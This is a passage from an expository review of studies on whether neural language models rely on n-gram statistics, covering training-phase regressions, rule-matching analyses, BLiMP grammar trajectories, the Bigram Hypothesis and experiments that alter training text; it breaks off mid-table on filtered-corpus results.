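*Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (Michaelov, Levy and Bergen, 2025) reports the broadest comparison, which covers 1,418 checkpoints from three groups of models.

| Models | Architecture | Parameters | Training text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | Transformer | 14 million to 12 billion | The Pile, 300 billion tokens |
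| Open-GPT2 | Transformer | 117 and 345 million | OpenWebText |
| Parc | Transformer, Mamba and RWKV | 130 to 169 million | OpenWebText, about 2 billion tokens |

Mamba and RWKV are newer architectures that keep a running record of earlier words, as an LSTM does. Michaelov and colleagues trained the 18 Parc models themselves, six of each architecture. They trained models with the same random seed on the same text in the same order.

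The test used sentences from a large collection of web pages, excluding any that occurred in the training texts. It used one word from each sentence, always the fifth or later. The main analysis covered 77,999 words, and a further 39,474 served as a check. Every word had to be a single token for all the models. This leaves out most rare words, whose n-gram counts are least reliable.

In all three architectures, the correlation with n-gram probabilities peaked first for single words during training, then for bigrams, and so on up to 5-grams. As the correlation with longer n-grams rose, the correlation with shorter ones fell. The architectures also behaved very similarly, with a correlation of at least 0.93 between the log probabilities of any two Parc models at the same step from step 80 onwards.

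Michaelov and colleagues then predicted each model's log probabilities by regression, with three predictors:

log P(word) ≈ a + b₁ × log unigram probability + b₅ × log 5-gram probability + bₛ × similarity

Similarity here means how close a word is in meaning to the words before it. It is measured by comparing the word's vector, which is derived from the contexts in which the word occurs, with the average vector of its context. Putting all variables on the same scale made it possible to compare the coefficients b₁, b₅ and bₛ.

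At first b₁ rose steeply, while b₅ stayed at zero or slightly below. Then b₁ fell and b₅ rose, and finally both levelled off. Similarity began to matter early and continued to matter.

According to the paper's abstract, the three predictors explain up to 98% of the variance. This figure comes from the early stage, when word frequency had its greatest effect and R² peaked at 0.86 to 0.98, depending on the model. In Chang and colleagues' experiment, models at the same stage could not yet write a sentence and generated phrases like "of the first of the same".

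R² then fell sharply. It levelled off in models with fewer than about 500 million parameters and dropped furthest in the largest Pythia models, but after the first steps of training it never fell below 0.5. Frequency, 5-grams and similarity together therefore still account for at least half of the variance in fully trained models, but the share that depends on word sequences could be considerably smaller.

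Michaelov and colleagues also swapped the sources of the n-gram counts, using OpenWebText for models trained on the Pile and vice versa. The fit hardly changed, so the regression seems to capture patterns common to English text in general. It gives little evidence that a model has stored the counts of its own training text.

Word frequency kept a positive coefficient even when the regression included 5-gram probability. Michaelov and colleagues conclude that models give too much weight to frequent words. But many 5-gram probabilities are estimated from only a few occurrences or by backoff, and a better estimate would adjust them using shorter sequences and single words. A model that made this adjustment well would also show a positive coefficient for frequency. Michaelov and Levy (2026) similarly suggest in *N-gram-like Language Models Predict Naturalistic Reading Time Best* that neural models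 may simply have learned a better form of smoothing.

### Larger models follow longer n-grams

By the end of training, small and large models correlate similarly with 5-gram probabilities, but large models move further from unigram and bigram probabilities. The regression shows the same difference, with b₁ falling further and b₅ rising higher in large models. Michaelov and colleagues suggest that small models may have to rely on short sequences because they have less capacity. They add that the largest Pythia models already do better on standard benchmarks when their R² is falling most, so these models are probably also using more complex information.

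*On the scaling relationship between cloze probabilities and language model next-token prediction* (2026) compares Pythia's predictions with people's guesses at missing words and with 5-gram scores from Wikipedia. The correlation with the 5-gram scores fell from 0.57 in the 70-million-parameter model to 0.44 in the 2.8-billion-parameter model. This appears to conflict with Michaelov and colleagues' 5-gram results, but they counted 5-grams in the Pile or OpenWebText and used a different set of words. Their coefficient b₅ also measures what 5-grams contribute beyond word frequency, whereas a plain correlation includes the effect of frequency. A larger model could therefore have a lower correlation with 5-gram scores but a higher b₅.

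The same study found lower correlations in models trained on a version of the Pile without duplicates. This is closer to causal evidence than the comparison of sizes, because the training text changed. But removing duplicates changes much more than the counts of a few word sequences.

A shift towards longer n-grams would also fit the memo trap results, where most larger models were worse at avoiding the familiar ending of "Absence makes the heart grow". To predict "fonder", a model must have learned a long sequence. Liu and colleagues likewise found that text from larger models agreed slightly more often with an n-gram model with no limit on sequence length.

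### Choosing the best rule for each prediction

Nguyen (2024), in *Understanding Transformers via N-gram Statistics*, measures how often a transformer's prediction matches that of at least one n-gram rule. Each rule looks at up to seven preceding tokens and keeps each one, drops it, or replaces it with a wildcard that matches any token. After "the old cabinet", for example, one rule counts what follows "the old cabinet" in the training text. Another drops "old" and counts what follows "the cabinet". A third replaces "old" with a wildcard, so it counts what follows any phrase of the form "the ... cabinet" with one token in the gap. With seven tokens of context there are 378 different rules.

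For every prediction, Nguyen computed the distribution given by each rule and picked the rule whose distribution was closest to the transformer's. He then checked whether that rule and the transformer gave the highest probability to the same next token. The transformers trained on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories written by GPT-4, had 160 million parameters, and those trained on Wikipedia had 1.4 billion.

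| Rules available | TinyStories, same top token (%) | Wikipedia, same top token (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Always use the longest sequence found in the training text | 56.7 | 43.9 |
| Choose how many of the last seven tokens to use | 65.2 | 52.7 |
| Also drop tokens in between | 71.2 | 59.0 |
| Also use wildcards | 78.9 | 67.7 |

The usually quoted figures, 79% and 68%, come from the bottom row. Only the top row describes an n-gram model that could make predictions by itself, because in every other row the transformer's prediction determines which rule is used. The second row uses the same kind of n-gram as the first, but choosing its length separately for each prediction adds almost 9 points on both datasets.

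For example, after "the keys to the cabinet", a rule that keeps "keys" may favor "are", while a rule that keeps only "the cabinet" favors "is". Nguyen's procedure can select whichever rule agrees with the transformer's prediction, so either verb can count as a match, although only "are" is grammatical. The match rate therefore cannot show whether the transformer used the head of the subject or the nearest words.

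Nguyen recognizes that with too many rules, a match could become trivial. If every token in the vocabulary had a rule that always predicted it, some rule would match the transformer's top prediction every time. Such rules would still be far from the transformer's full distribution whenever several continuations were plausible, so he also reports distances. On TinyStories, the average variational distance fell from 0.466 with the single backoff rule to 0.274 with the full set, and on Wikipedia it fell from 0.600 to 0.388. Even the best rule on Wikipedia therefore places, on average, more than a third of its probability on different tokens than the transformer does.

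He calls the rules descriptive rather than explanatory because the method gives no way to tell in advance which rule will fit. The best rule matched the model's predictions most closely in contexts where five transformers, trained on the same text in different orders, agreed with one another. These contexts included some that were rare in the training text.

Nguyen's measurements during training agree with the other studies. The transformer's predictions first moved closer to rules with up to four tokens of context and then moved away from them, but they kept getting closer to rules with six or seven tokens. Model size had little effect. On Wikipedia, as the model grew from 160 million to 1.4 billion parameters, the distance to the best rule with up to three tokens rose from 0.527 to 0.543, and the distance to the best rule with up to seven tokens fell from 0.397 to 0.388.

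### Why perfect syntax would also produce a match

None of these measurements shows that a model uses n-grams, because grammatical text has regular n-grams. Suppose that a model knows the true probability of "is" after every possible beginning of a sentence. The trigram probability of "is" after "the cabinet" is an average of those true probabilities:

P(is | the cabinet) = Σ P(is | c) × P(c | the cabinet)

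The sum covers every full context c that ends in "the cabinet". Suppose the subject is plural in a tenth of these contexts, as in "the keys to the cabinet", and the model gives "is" a probability of zero there and 0.056 in the rest. The average is about 0.05. In nine cases out of ten, the model's probability is close to the trigram probability, even though the model never makes an agreement error.

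N-gram predictions often match human writing too, though this is not evidence that the writers chose their words by counting sequences. Liu and colleagues built n-gram models from 360 billion tokens of the Pile and tested them on other documents in the same collection. They counted a prediction as correct if the model assigned the actual next token a probability above 0.5. A 5-gram model was correct for 29% of tokens, and a model with no limit on context length was correct for 47%. The unlimited model was correct for more than 75% of tokens whose longest matching context had at least 15 tokens.

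Michaelov and Levy found that the language models whose predictions were closest to n-gram probabilities also best predicted how long people look at each word, as measured in records of their eye movements. They point out that readers usually spend less than 250 milliseconds on a word, which is probably too little time to work out how it fits with everything before it. They do not argue that people understand sentences through n-grams alone.

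*A Systematic Analysis of the Predictive Power of LM Surprisal in Reading Chinese* (2026) found that models that moved away from trigram probabilities by similar amounts differed greatly in how much worse they became at predicting reading times. Resemblance to n-grams therefore explains only part of the decline.

### What the unexplained variance might contain

It would be just as wrong to treat the variance that n-grams leave unexplained, up to half in Michaelov and colleagues' regression, as a measure of syntax. It could reflect syntax, but also facts about the world, the topic of the text, memorized sequences longer than five words, or finer distinctions of meaning than the similarity measure captures. Errors in the n-gram estimates also add to it.

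Subject-verb agreement can account for only a tiny part of the variance in log probabilities, because few words in ordinary text are verbs that follow an attractor (a noun that differs in number from the subject). Suppose, with invented numbers, that 2 words in 1,000 are such verbs and that log probabilities have a standard deviation of 4 bits, or a variance of 16. Suppose also that a neural model matches the 5-gram model on every other word but gives these verbs log probabilities 4 bits higher, enough to get all of them right. The mean squared difference between the models is 0.002 × 4², or 0.032, which is 0.2% of the variance. The 5-gram model would explain 99.8% of the variance in the neural model's log probabilities and still choose the wrong verb form in the sentences that test for syntax.

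### What a comparison would need to show reliance

Nguyen's 79% would be easier to interpret if he had also computed a baseline by applying the same procedure to the words people actually wrote, choosing the best of the 378 rules each time. If the rules matched human text equally often, we could learn little about transformers from the 79% figure.

The comparison should also cover both verb forms and include sentences in which grammar and n-grams favor different verbs. For example, researchers could replace "cabinet" in "the keys to the cabinet" with hundreds of other singular nouns and calculate how strongly a neural model prefers "are" to "is" after each one. The correct verb is always "are", so if the preference weakened after nouns that "is" often follows in the training text, local statistics would be a likely cause. But the nouns would also differ in meaning, so this would still be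 only a correlation.

Belrose and colleagues propose two conditions for saying that a model uses only simple statistics. Replacing an example's simple statistics with those of another category should make the model assign the example to that category, and removing all more complex patterns should not harm the model's performance. They tested both conditions on image classifiers. When they gave pictures of one kind of object the average colors and similar statistics of another kind, networks early in training often classified the pictures as the second kind.

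For language models, they tested only the second condition, with the artificial n-gram text. The first condition is harder to apply to language because editing a test sentence does not change the word statistics a model has already learned. Researchers have to alter the training text or intervene inside the network to change those statistics.

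## Grammar tests repeated during training

Michaelov and colleagues found that, early in training, a network's predictions resemble bigram probabilities. If the network predicts each word mainly from the previous one at that stage, its answers to grammar tests should get worse on some types of sentence and better on others.

The table shows the results of three simple strategies for choosing between "is" and "are".

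| Beginning of sentence | Always choose "is" | Match the previous noun | Match the subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| The athlete … | right | right | right |
| The athletes … | wrong | right | right |
| The athlete near the bike … | right | right | right |
| The athlete near the bikes … | right | wrong | right |
| The athletes near the bikes … | wrong | right | right |
| The athletes near the bike … | wrong | wrong | right |

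If a model switches from always choosing "is" to matching the previous noun, its average accuracy on the four sentences with a second noun stays at 50%, because it gains one correct answer and loses another. To see the switch, researchers have to test successive checkpoints and report accuracy separately for each type of sentence.

### From the more frequent verb form to the nearest noun

In *Disaggregation Reveals Hidden Training Dynamics*, James Michaelov and Catherine Arnett repeated grammar tests during the training of ten versions of each Pythia model from 14 million to 410 million parameters. The versions differ in their random starting values and the order of their training text, so a pattern common to all ten is unlikely to be due to chance. The test sentences came from BIG-bench, a large collection of tests for language models, and from a 1992 psychology experiment on agreement errors.

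Average accuracy barely improved until between steps 256 and 512, but accuracy on individual sentence types changed earlier. At first, the models almost always gave "is" a higher probability than "are". Between about steps 128 and 512, accuracy rose sharply on sentences like "The athletes" and "The athletes near the bikes". Accuracy fell sharply on "The athlete near the bikes" and did not yet rise on "The athletes near the bike". This is the switch from the first strategy in the table to the second. Accuracy then improved on all types until the end of training.

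Other verbs went through the same stages in reverse, starting with a preference for the plural. This fits the frequencies in the training text, where "is" occurs 2.06 billion times and "are" 816 million times, but "admire" occurs about nine times as often as "admires". The count for "admire" includes phrases such as "to admire". The early preference was much weaker for "stimulate" than for the other verbs, and its two forms also have the most even counts of the verbs tested, at about two to one.

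The models split the singular forms of some verbs into two tokens. To predict the second token of "admires" after "the athlete", a model needs both the verb's first token and the noun before it, which makes two tokens of context instead of one. The models began to follow the nearest noun later in training for these verbs than for other verbs, as we would expect if they learned to use one token of context before two.

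Michaelov and Arnett scored these verbs by adding the log probabilities of the two tokens. When they averaged the log probabilities instead, the two-token singular always scored higher than the one-token plural after the early stages of training, whether or not the singular was grammatical. This is probably because the second token is easy to predict once the first is known, which raises the average.

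The results don't show whether the models were strictly following n-gram statistics or learning more generally to use longer contexts. A linear rule of agreeing with the most recent noun would also produce the second stage. Repeating the test with many different nouns, as with the cabinet sentence, could help distinguish this rule from reliance on n-gram statistics.

Michaelov and Arnett also suggest that n-gram-like behavior, besides complicating the tests, may explain much of a model's grammatical output. Related words in ordinary text are usually close together, so a model could produce mostly grammatical sentences using little more than local context.

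### Test sets that change in opposite directions

BLiMP allows the same comparison across more constructions. In *The Grammar-Learning Trajectories of Neural Language Models*, Choshen, Hacohen and colleagues (2021) trained small versions of GPT-2 and another transformer and recorded their accuracy on each of BLiMP's 67 sets at successive checkpoints. They correlated these 67 scores with those of simpler models. A high correlation means that two models tend to do well or badly on the same sets, even if their averages differ.

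A unigram model, which ignores context, got seven sets completely right and eight completely wrong. In one of the seven, every correct sentence has a pronoun such as "she" where the incorrect one has "herself", so choosing the more common word is always right. The smallest GPT-2 resembled the unigram model at first, but its correlation with that model soon dropped. Its correlations with bigram to 5-gram models also peaked early and then declined, and the correlation with the bigram model was eventually the highest.

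At the very start of training, however, GPT-2 resembled an altered version of itself more than it resembled any n-gram model. Choshen and colleagues had altered this version so that it received the preceding words without their order. The resemblance suggests that GPT-2 learned which words occur together before it learned which word follows which, though the two may also have been similar simply because both were neural networks trained in the same way.

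Bunzeck and Zarrieß (2024), in *Fifty shapes of BLiMP*, tracked six Pythia models and four very small Llama-type models through one pass over their training text. In 22% of the Pythia learning curves and 27% of the Llama curves, accuracy fell and stayed lower or never settled. Within subject-verb agreement and some question types, the curves for different test sets were sometimes almost mirror images, especially in smaller models. A single preference that helps on one set and hurts on another would produce this pattern.

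### The Bigram Hypothesis

In 2026, a team at the University of Connecticut proposed the Bigram Hypothesis, which holds that misleading word pairs early in training can cause lasting errors. On their account, if word pairs strongly favor the wrong sentence while the network still predicts roughly like a bigram model, the network's internal organization forms around that preference. The evidence for the right sentence comes later and is weaker, so reversing the error takes a lot of training.

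The team trained a 12-layer transformer of Meta's OPT design on 100 million words from BabyLM, a collection of text for training small models on about as much language as a child encounters. At successive checkpoints, they measured the average perplexity of the right and wrong sentences in each BLiMP set. The right sentences had lower perplexity from early on in 34 sets, and only later in another nine. In the remaining 24, the wrong sentences had lower perplexity early in training, and in 23 of these they still did at the end.

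One of the team's examples pairs "Patrick is irritating to talk to" with "Patrick is about to talk to". In the first sentence, Patrick is the person someone talks to, so the final "to" needs no object after it. Linguists call this tough-movement, and adjectives such as "irritating", "easy" and "tough" allow it. "About" does not, so the second sentence is missing an object.

The sentences differ in only two word pairs. One has "is irritating" and "irritating to", and the other has "is about" and "about to". For the second sentence, the bigram perplexity over these pairs is:

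perplexity = 1 / √(P(about | is) × P(to | about))

Using counts from a large collection of American English, the team obtained a perplexity of 96.1 for the wrong sentence and 1351.2 for the right one. "About" follows "is" 649 times as often as "irritating" does. "To" is about three times as likely after "irritating" as after "about", but this offsets little of the difference. Squaring the ratio of the two perplexities, which is about 14, shows that a bigram model assigns the wrong pair of words about 200 times the probability of the right one. The missing object doesn't affect the calculation because it is at the end of the sentence.

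### Where word pairs help and where they mislead

The team went through the 58 early sets by hand, judging which sentence the word pairs favored. They left out nine sets in which the perplexities barely differed and five in which the sentences were badly matched. One of these five includes the sentences "Robert has saluted" and "Robert has gone to", where word pairs favor the wrong one mainly because "go to" is so common. Of the remaining 44 sets, the model got 30 right early and 14 wrong. The team judged that word pairs or slightly longer sequences favored the right sentence in all 30 sets the model got right and the wrong sentence in 12 of the 14 it got wrong.

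The two tables below list the main constructions with simplified examples. The last column shows the accuracy of a different model, a GPT-2 with 124 million parameters. Renduchintala and Bhatia (2026) trained it on 100 million tokens of web text for *Heterogeneity in Formal Linguistic Competence of Language Models*.

In these constructions, familiar word pairs favor the right sentence.

| Construction | Example (right / wrong) | Familiar pair | GPT-2 (%) |
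|---|---|---|---|
| Determiner and noun | Rachelle had bought that chair / chairs | that chair | 98.5 |
| Passive | The guests were insulted / smiled by Tina | were insulted | 88.8 |
| Pronoun as subject | Tara thinks that she / herself left | that she | 100.0 |
| "Ever" with negation | Bruce had not / probably ever left | not ever | 99.0 |
| Statement after a verb | Brett knew that / what many waiters find glasses | knew that | 95.0 |

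In these, they favor the wrong one.

| Construction | Example (right / wrong) | Familiar pair | GPT-2 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question word after a verb | Brett knew what / that many waiters find | knew that | 52.2 |
| The same, with a relative clause added | Brett knew what / that many waiters that annoyed Sara find | knew that | 23.8 |
| Wh-island | Who have the men revealed they helped? / Who have the men revealed who helped? | revealed who | 67.8 |
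| Tough-movement | Patrick is irritating / about to talk to | is about | 57.3 |
| "Only" with "ever" | Only a man that Tim knows has ever left / A man that only Tim knows has ever left | that only | 20.9 |
| Question with "ever" | Had Bruce ever left? / Bruce had ever left? | had ever | 30.8 |
| Reflexive moved to the front | It's herself that Karen criticized / that criticized Karen | that criticized | 37.2 |
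| Question about part of a subject | Who does Tim's attacking Claire irritate? / Who does Tim's attacking irritate Claire? | a noun at the end | 40.4 |
| Verb after a relative clause | Boys that annoy Natalie suffer / suffers | Natalie suffers | 62.6 |

The tests of determiner-noun agreement and the passive are easy because "that chairs" and "were smiled" rarely occur, so a bigram model can assign them low probability without representing grammatical number or which verbs take an object.

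A wh-island is a clause that already begins with a question word, such as "who helped". English does not allow another question word to be moved out of it, so the "who" at the start of the wrong sentence has no grammatical role. A bigram model misses this error because that "who" is several words away from the clause. The model only compares "revealed who" with "revealed they", and "revealed they" is the rarer pair, probably because people often write "revealed that they".

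A model that always favors "that" after "knew" is right when the following clause is complete ("many waiters find glasses") and wrong when the clause lacks an object ("many waiters find"). GPT-2 scores 95.0% on the complete clauses and 52.2% on the incomplete ones. With a relative clause in between, the scores are 97.5% and 23.8%.

The strongest evidence of reliance on n-gram statistics comes from another set of questions, which includes "Which bikes is John fixing?" and the ungrammatical "Which is John fixing bikes?" The grammatical version contains the odd-looking pair "bikes is". The Connecticut team's model favored the ungrammatical sentences in this set overall, but it strongly favored the grammatical ones when the noun was singular, as in "Which bike is John fixing?" The two kinds of question have the same grammatical structure and differ only in the noun's number. Still, a linear rule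 that matches each verb to the noun before it would produce the same difference.

### How strong the evidence is

The team's judgments fit the hypothesis in 42 of 44 sets, but the team made them after learning which sets the model had got wrong, and had some freedom in choosing which sequence to count. They explained most sets by word pairs and some by sequences of three or four words, and marked one of the 12 misleading sets with question marks. In one set that they explained by three-word sequences, an adjective comes between the determiner and the noun, as in "that nice man". The results of the 5-gram model tested by Warstadt and colleagues suggest that such sequences are often too rare to help.

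The survey also left out the nine sets that the model learned late, including both sets on ellipsis, the construction on which the 5-gram model did worst. If word pairs are also misleading in the ellipsis sets, the model learned those sets anyway, which the hypothesis does not predict. The team planned to test the hypothesis numerically with a bigram model built from the same BabyLM text, but it appears not to have published any results.

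The team's model was also weak, with an overall BLiMP accuracy below the 5-gram model's 61.2%. The amount of training text cannot explain this. Bunzeck and Zarrieß reached 67% with only 3 million parameters after a single pass over BabyLM's 100 million words, and Bazin and colleagues list models trained on similar collections of the same size that scored between 77% and 86%. One possible explanation is the learning rate, which controls how much the model changes at each step. The team raised it gradually over the first 32,000 steps, but their analysis covers only 30,000. The model may therefore have been undertrained throughout, and some of its "lasting" errors might have disappeared later.

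Average perplexity adds further uncertainty because a few sentences with very high values can dominate it, so it can lead to a different conclusion from the usual count of correct pairs. Suppose, with invented numbers, that nine right sentences have a perplexity of 50 and their wrong counterparts 60, while in a tenth pair the right sentence has 900 and the wrong one 600. The model is right on nine pairs out of ten, but the average perplexity is higher for the right sentences (135) than for the wrong ones (114). Perplexity also averages over the tokens in a sentence, which favors words split into easily predicted pieces, as Michaelov and Arnett found with two-token verbs.

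Comparison with Renduchintala and Bhatia's GPT-2 can show which errors are peculiar to the team's model. GPT-2 scored below 50% on only eight of the 24 sets that the team classed as wrong early, and above 90% on four. A small model trained on this much text can therefore avoid most of these errors.

The same comparison also gives the hypothesis some support. GPT-2 scored below 50% on six of the 12 sets where the team judged word pairs misleading, but on only one of the 30 where it judged them helpful. The team did not base its judgments on GPT-2, so hindsight about one model cannot fully explain the difference. Constructions with misleading word pairs do seem to be hard for small models. It is less certain that the pairs cause the errors, because many of these constructions are also rare and have related words far apart.

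### Whether more training text removes the errors

The benefit of more training text to average scores declines quickly. *When Do You Need Billions of Words of Pretraining Data?* (2020) found that BLiMP accuracy improved most between 1 million and 100 million words and gained only about 6 points from further data. Graichen and colleagues estimated a gain of 2 points per trillion training tokens from a regression over 134 published BLiMP results.

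The averages again hide large differences between sets, as Renduchintala and Bhatia's comparison shows.

| Model and training text | All sets (%) | "Only" with "ever" (%) | Reflexive moved to the front (%) | Question about part of a subject (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 100 million tokens | 74.8 | 20.9 | 37.2 | 40.4 |
| GPT-2, 10 billion tokens | 80.1 | 57.8 | 36.2 | 44.5 |
| Llama 3 8B, over 15 trillion tokens | 83.4 | 61.3 | 55.0 | 56.4 |
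| Llama 3 70B, over 15 trillion tokens | 84.2 | 63.8 | 49.6 | 49.9 |

The same small model went from far below chance to above chance on "only" with "ever" when trained on a hundred times more text, so an early error need not be permanent. Even the 70-billion-parameter model performed at chance on the other two constructions. GPT-2's accuracy on fronted reflexives first rose and then gradually fell during training on 10 billion tokens, which also does not fit the idea of an early error that simply persists.

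Renduchintala and Bhatia suspected that ordinary text contains too few examples of these constructions. For each of the nine sets on which GPT-2 scored below 50%, they trained a new model, replacing 1% of the training text with documents written by another language model. Each document included a sentence of the target construction, about 3,000 in total. Accuracy rose on eight of the nine sets. For the fronted reflexives, about 30 sentences were enough to raise accuracy from 37.2% to 72.3%.

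For each set, the table compares these gains with the best score from a model whose added text targeted one of the other eight.

| Construction | Ordinary text (%) | Text for this set (%) | Best with text for another set (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reflexive moved to the front | 37.2 | 78.9 | 50.8 |
| "Only" with "ever" | 20.9 | 69.4 | 45.4 |
| Question with "ever" | 30.8 | 44.2 | 38.3 |
| Question word after a verb, with a relative clause added | 23.8 | 41.2 | 33.3 |
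| Question about part of a subject | 40.4 | 52.2 | 49.5 |
| Reflexive after a relative clause | 49.0 | 46.0 | 51.9 |

The added examples clearly caused the gain on fronted reflexives, but it is less certain that they caused some of the smaller gains. For example, accuracy on questions about part of a subject rose almost as much when the added text was meant to teach questions with "ever". Each figure appears to come from a single training run, and scores varied considerably between runs even on sets that the added text did not target.

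The model improved on every set except one, which has sentences like "Women that know Alice hurt themselves", where the wrong version ends in "herself". Renduchintala and Bhatia suggest that the nearby noun "Alice" misleads the model, which may need many more examples.

They conclude that lack of data, not the design of the network, causes most of these errors. The experiment supports this for several constructions, but it does not show that the models learned the grammatical rules. The added sentences followed templates for the tested constructions, so they also made the word sequences of the right answers more familiar. In one case, the improvement seems to come partly from a weaker general preference for "that", which would raise accuracy where "what" is correct and lower it where "that" is correct. Adding sentences with "what" in incomplete clauses with a relative clause raised the model's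 accuracy on such clauses by 17 points, but lowered its accuracy on the matching complete clauses, where "that" is correct, from 97.5% to 92.4%.

The experiment also cannot show whether early errors become entrenched, because the added sentences were in the training text from the start. Researchers could test this by adding the same sentences to one model's training text from the start and to another's only after the error has appeared. If the Bigram Hypothesis is correct, the second model should need many more examples to reach the same accuracy.

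## Experiments that change what the model is trained on

If two networks have the same design and training settings but learn from different texts, a consistent difference in their grammar must come from the texts. Retraining can therefore provide causal evidence, which correlations alone cannot. If a researcher changes the n-gram counts in the training text, only a network that relies on those counts should give different answers.

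Renduchintala and Bhatia added sentences to GPT-2's training text. Other researchers have trained networks to avoid n-gram predictions, removed whole constructions from the training text, or invented small languages in which they could set how often two words occur together.

### Training a network against a trigram model

Wick, Silverstein and colleagues (2020), in *Detecting and Exorcising Statistical Demons from Language Models*, made an early attempt to remove n-gram statistics from a network. They first fitted a trigram model to the training text and used it to generate new text. Each generated word follows plausibly from the two before it, but the sentences make little sense as a whole, such as one about an organization whose "desire for pork tends to lock in business long-term".

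They then measured the perplexity of neural models on this artificial text, and took a low value as a sign that a model had learned trigram statistics. LSTMs had lower perplexity when they had more parameters, more training text or longer training, although the largest one's perplexity began to rise slightly after about 15 passes through the training text. Larger versions of GPT-2 also had lower perplexity than smaller ones.

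This does not show that the networks relied on trigrams. Trigram text consists of real English phrases, so a network that gets better at English should also get better at predicting most of it. As in the comparisons on ordinary text, verbs that agree with the wrong noun are too rare to affect average surprisal much. If they made up one word in 500 and each added 10 bits of surprisal for a network with perfect agreement, its perplexity would be only 1.4% higher.

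Wick and colleagues anticipated part of this objection. They replied that if English and trigram text were too similar, a network could not learn to predict one badly without also getting worse at the other. To test this, they trained LSTMs with a loss (the quantity that training minimizes) that has two parts:

loss = −Σ log P(x) − α Σ log(1 − P(x′))

Here x is each word of the real text, x′ is each word of the trigram text, and P is the probability the network gives a word based on the words before it. The first term is the usual loss, which falls as the network predicts real text better. The second is a penalty for predicting trigram text well, with its strength set by the weight α. With natural logarithms, the penalty is 2.3α for a word with a probability of 0.9, but only 0.01α for a word with a probability of 0.01. Wick and colleagues tried values of α up to 8.

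With the term log(1 − P), the penalty can never fall below zero. If a simpler loss subtracted the trigram text's surprisal from that of the real text, the network could lower the loss without limit by pushing the probability of a generated word towards zero.

In most of the LSTMs, the penalty raised perplexity greatly on the trigram text but much less on real text. The reply is therefore right that a network can treat the two differently. But it could do this by detecting that a passage is incoherent and assigning lower probabilities only there, so the result doesn't show what the network had relied on when predicting real sentences.

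### Fewer errors with attractors, more without

The effect on subject-verb agreement is more informative. Wick and colleagues trained a large LSTM and a pretrained GPT-2 on Linzen and colleagues' Wikipedia sentences, each with and without the penalty. The table shows the percentage of test sentences in which each model preferred the wrong verb.

| Attractors | Share of test cases (%) | LSTM, usual loss | LSTM, with penalty | GPT-2, usual loss | GPT-2, with penalty |
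|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80.75 | 0.7 | 1.2 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| 1 | 3.71 | 2.8 | 1.8 | 1.5 | 1.6 |
| 2 | 0.66 | 4.7 | 2.8 | 2.2 | 2.1 |
| 3 | 0.14 | 7.3 | 4.1 | 3.2 | 3.0 |
| 4 | 0.04 | 8.9 | 6.2 | 4.7 | 4.2 |
| 5 | 0.01 | 12.9 | 7.0 | 3.1 | 3.1 |

The penalty reduced the LSTM's errors in sentences with misleading nearby nouns (attractors) and increased them in sentences without attractors, as we would expect if the model had been relying on local statistics. Wick and colleagues attribute the increase to the short distance between subject and verb in sentences without attractors, where trigrams are a good substitute for syntax.

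About 81% of the test cases have no attractor, and fewer than 5% have between one and five. Most of the rest have intervening nouns with the same number as the subject. The shortcut therefore usually works. Multiplying the error rates by the number of sentences in each row shows that the penalty prevented roughly 800 errors in sentences with attractors but caused about 5,700 in sentences without them. Training a network only to predict ordinary text does little to discourage the shortcut.

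The largest improvement, from 12.9% to 7.0%, was measured on only 161 sentences, so it amounts to about ten fewer errors. The result for one attractor is more reliable because it comes from over 51,000 sentences.

The penalty barely changed GPT-2's performance. Ordinary training on the Wikipedia sentences had already lowered its error rate with one attractor from 14.8% to 1.5%, which left little room for improvement. The GPT-2 figures come from a single training run.

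The penalty may also have effects unrelated to trigrams. Generated sentences often begin with the same words as real ones, and there the two parts of the loss conflict. Suppose only two words can come next in some context, and one of them follows 90% of the time in both real and generated text. With α at 1, the loss is lowest when the network gives each word a probability of 0.5. With α at 8, it is lowest when the rarer word gets 0.81. The network can avoid these bad predictions only if earlier words reveal whether the text is real. The penalty therefore favors using longer contexts, but it can also damage predictions that need only a short one.

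Tests on Marvin and Linzen's template sentences suggest that such damage occurred. These results are for a small LSTM, on pairs whose verb was in its vocabulary. A penalty with α = 8 lowered accuracy from 100% to 84% on simple sentences, and from 96% to 74% when a prepositional phrase, where attractors occur, separated the subject from the verb. A weaker penalty did less harm, and α = 2 raised accuracy across an object relative clause from 76% to 80%.

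GPT-2's accuracy inside object relative clauses, as in "the farmer that the parents love", fell from 94% to 79% after ordinary training on the Wikipedia sentences, and the strongest penalty lowered it by only 2 more points. Wick and colleagues attribute the loss to the removal of trigram statistics, but most of it came from the ordinary training.

Wick and colleagues also generated text from bigram and 4-gram models. Bigram text helped the LSTMs less than trigram text did, while 4-gram text increased errors on sentences with one attractor. They suspect the 4-gram text was too similar to the training text. A comparison with text that is wrong in some other way, such as sentences with shuffled words, would show whether the improvement depends specifically on removing trigram statistics.

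### Removing a construction from the training text

A penalty changes many predictions at once. In filtered-corpus training, researchers instead remove the sentences that contain a particular construction, train a network on the rest, and test it on that construction. If the network passes, it must have generalized from other sentences, which linguists call indirect evidence. Patil, Jumelet and colleagues (2024) named the method in *Filtered Corpus Training (FiCT) Shows that Language Models Can Generalize from Indirect Evidence* and found such generalization for several constructions in BLiMP.

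However, indirect evidence can include word sequences, such as "who is", which led Kam and colleagues' bigram model to choose the correct questions. Experiments that filter the corpus therefore need to compare the neural model with an n-gram model trained on the same text.

In *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument*, Yang, Bisazza and colleagues (2026) tested models on PoSH-Bench, their benchmark of four constructions that linguists have used to argue that some grammar must be innate. They trained transformers, LSTMs and 5-gram models on 10, 30, 50 and 100 million words. The three smaller collections are mostly transcribed speech, and the range from 10 to 50 million words roughly matches what children hear by age five.

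For the three smaller sizes, they made one version with direct examples of the constructions and one without. Direct examples are sentences that support the grammatical rule and exclude simpler alternatives. For questions, the subject must contain a relative clause. For reflexives, at least two nouns or pronouns must come before a word like "herself". These questions make up only 0.22% of the text, and these reflexive sentences 0.067%. A check of 1,000 sentences of each kind that might have escaped removal found no missed questions and six missed reflexives.

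The table shows accuracy after training on 50 million words. The first figure in each cell is for the text without direct examples, and the second is for the text with them. Chance is 50%.

| Construction | Example (right / wrong) | Transformer | LSTM | 5-gram |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes/no questions | Will the man who did read the book leave? / Did the man who read the book will leave? | 53.8 / 54.1 | 45.8 / 48.2 | 56.9 / 50.1 |
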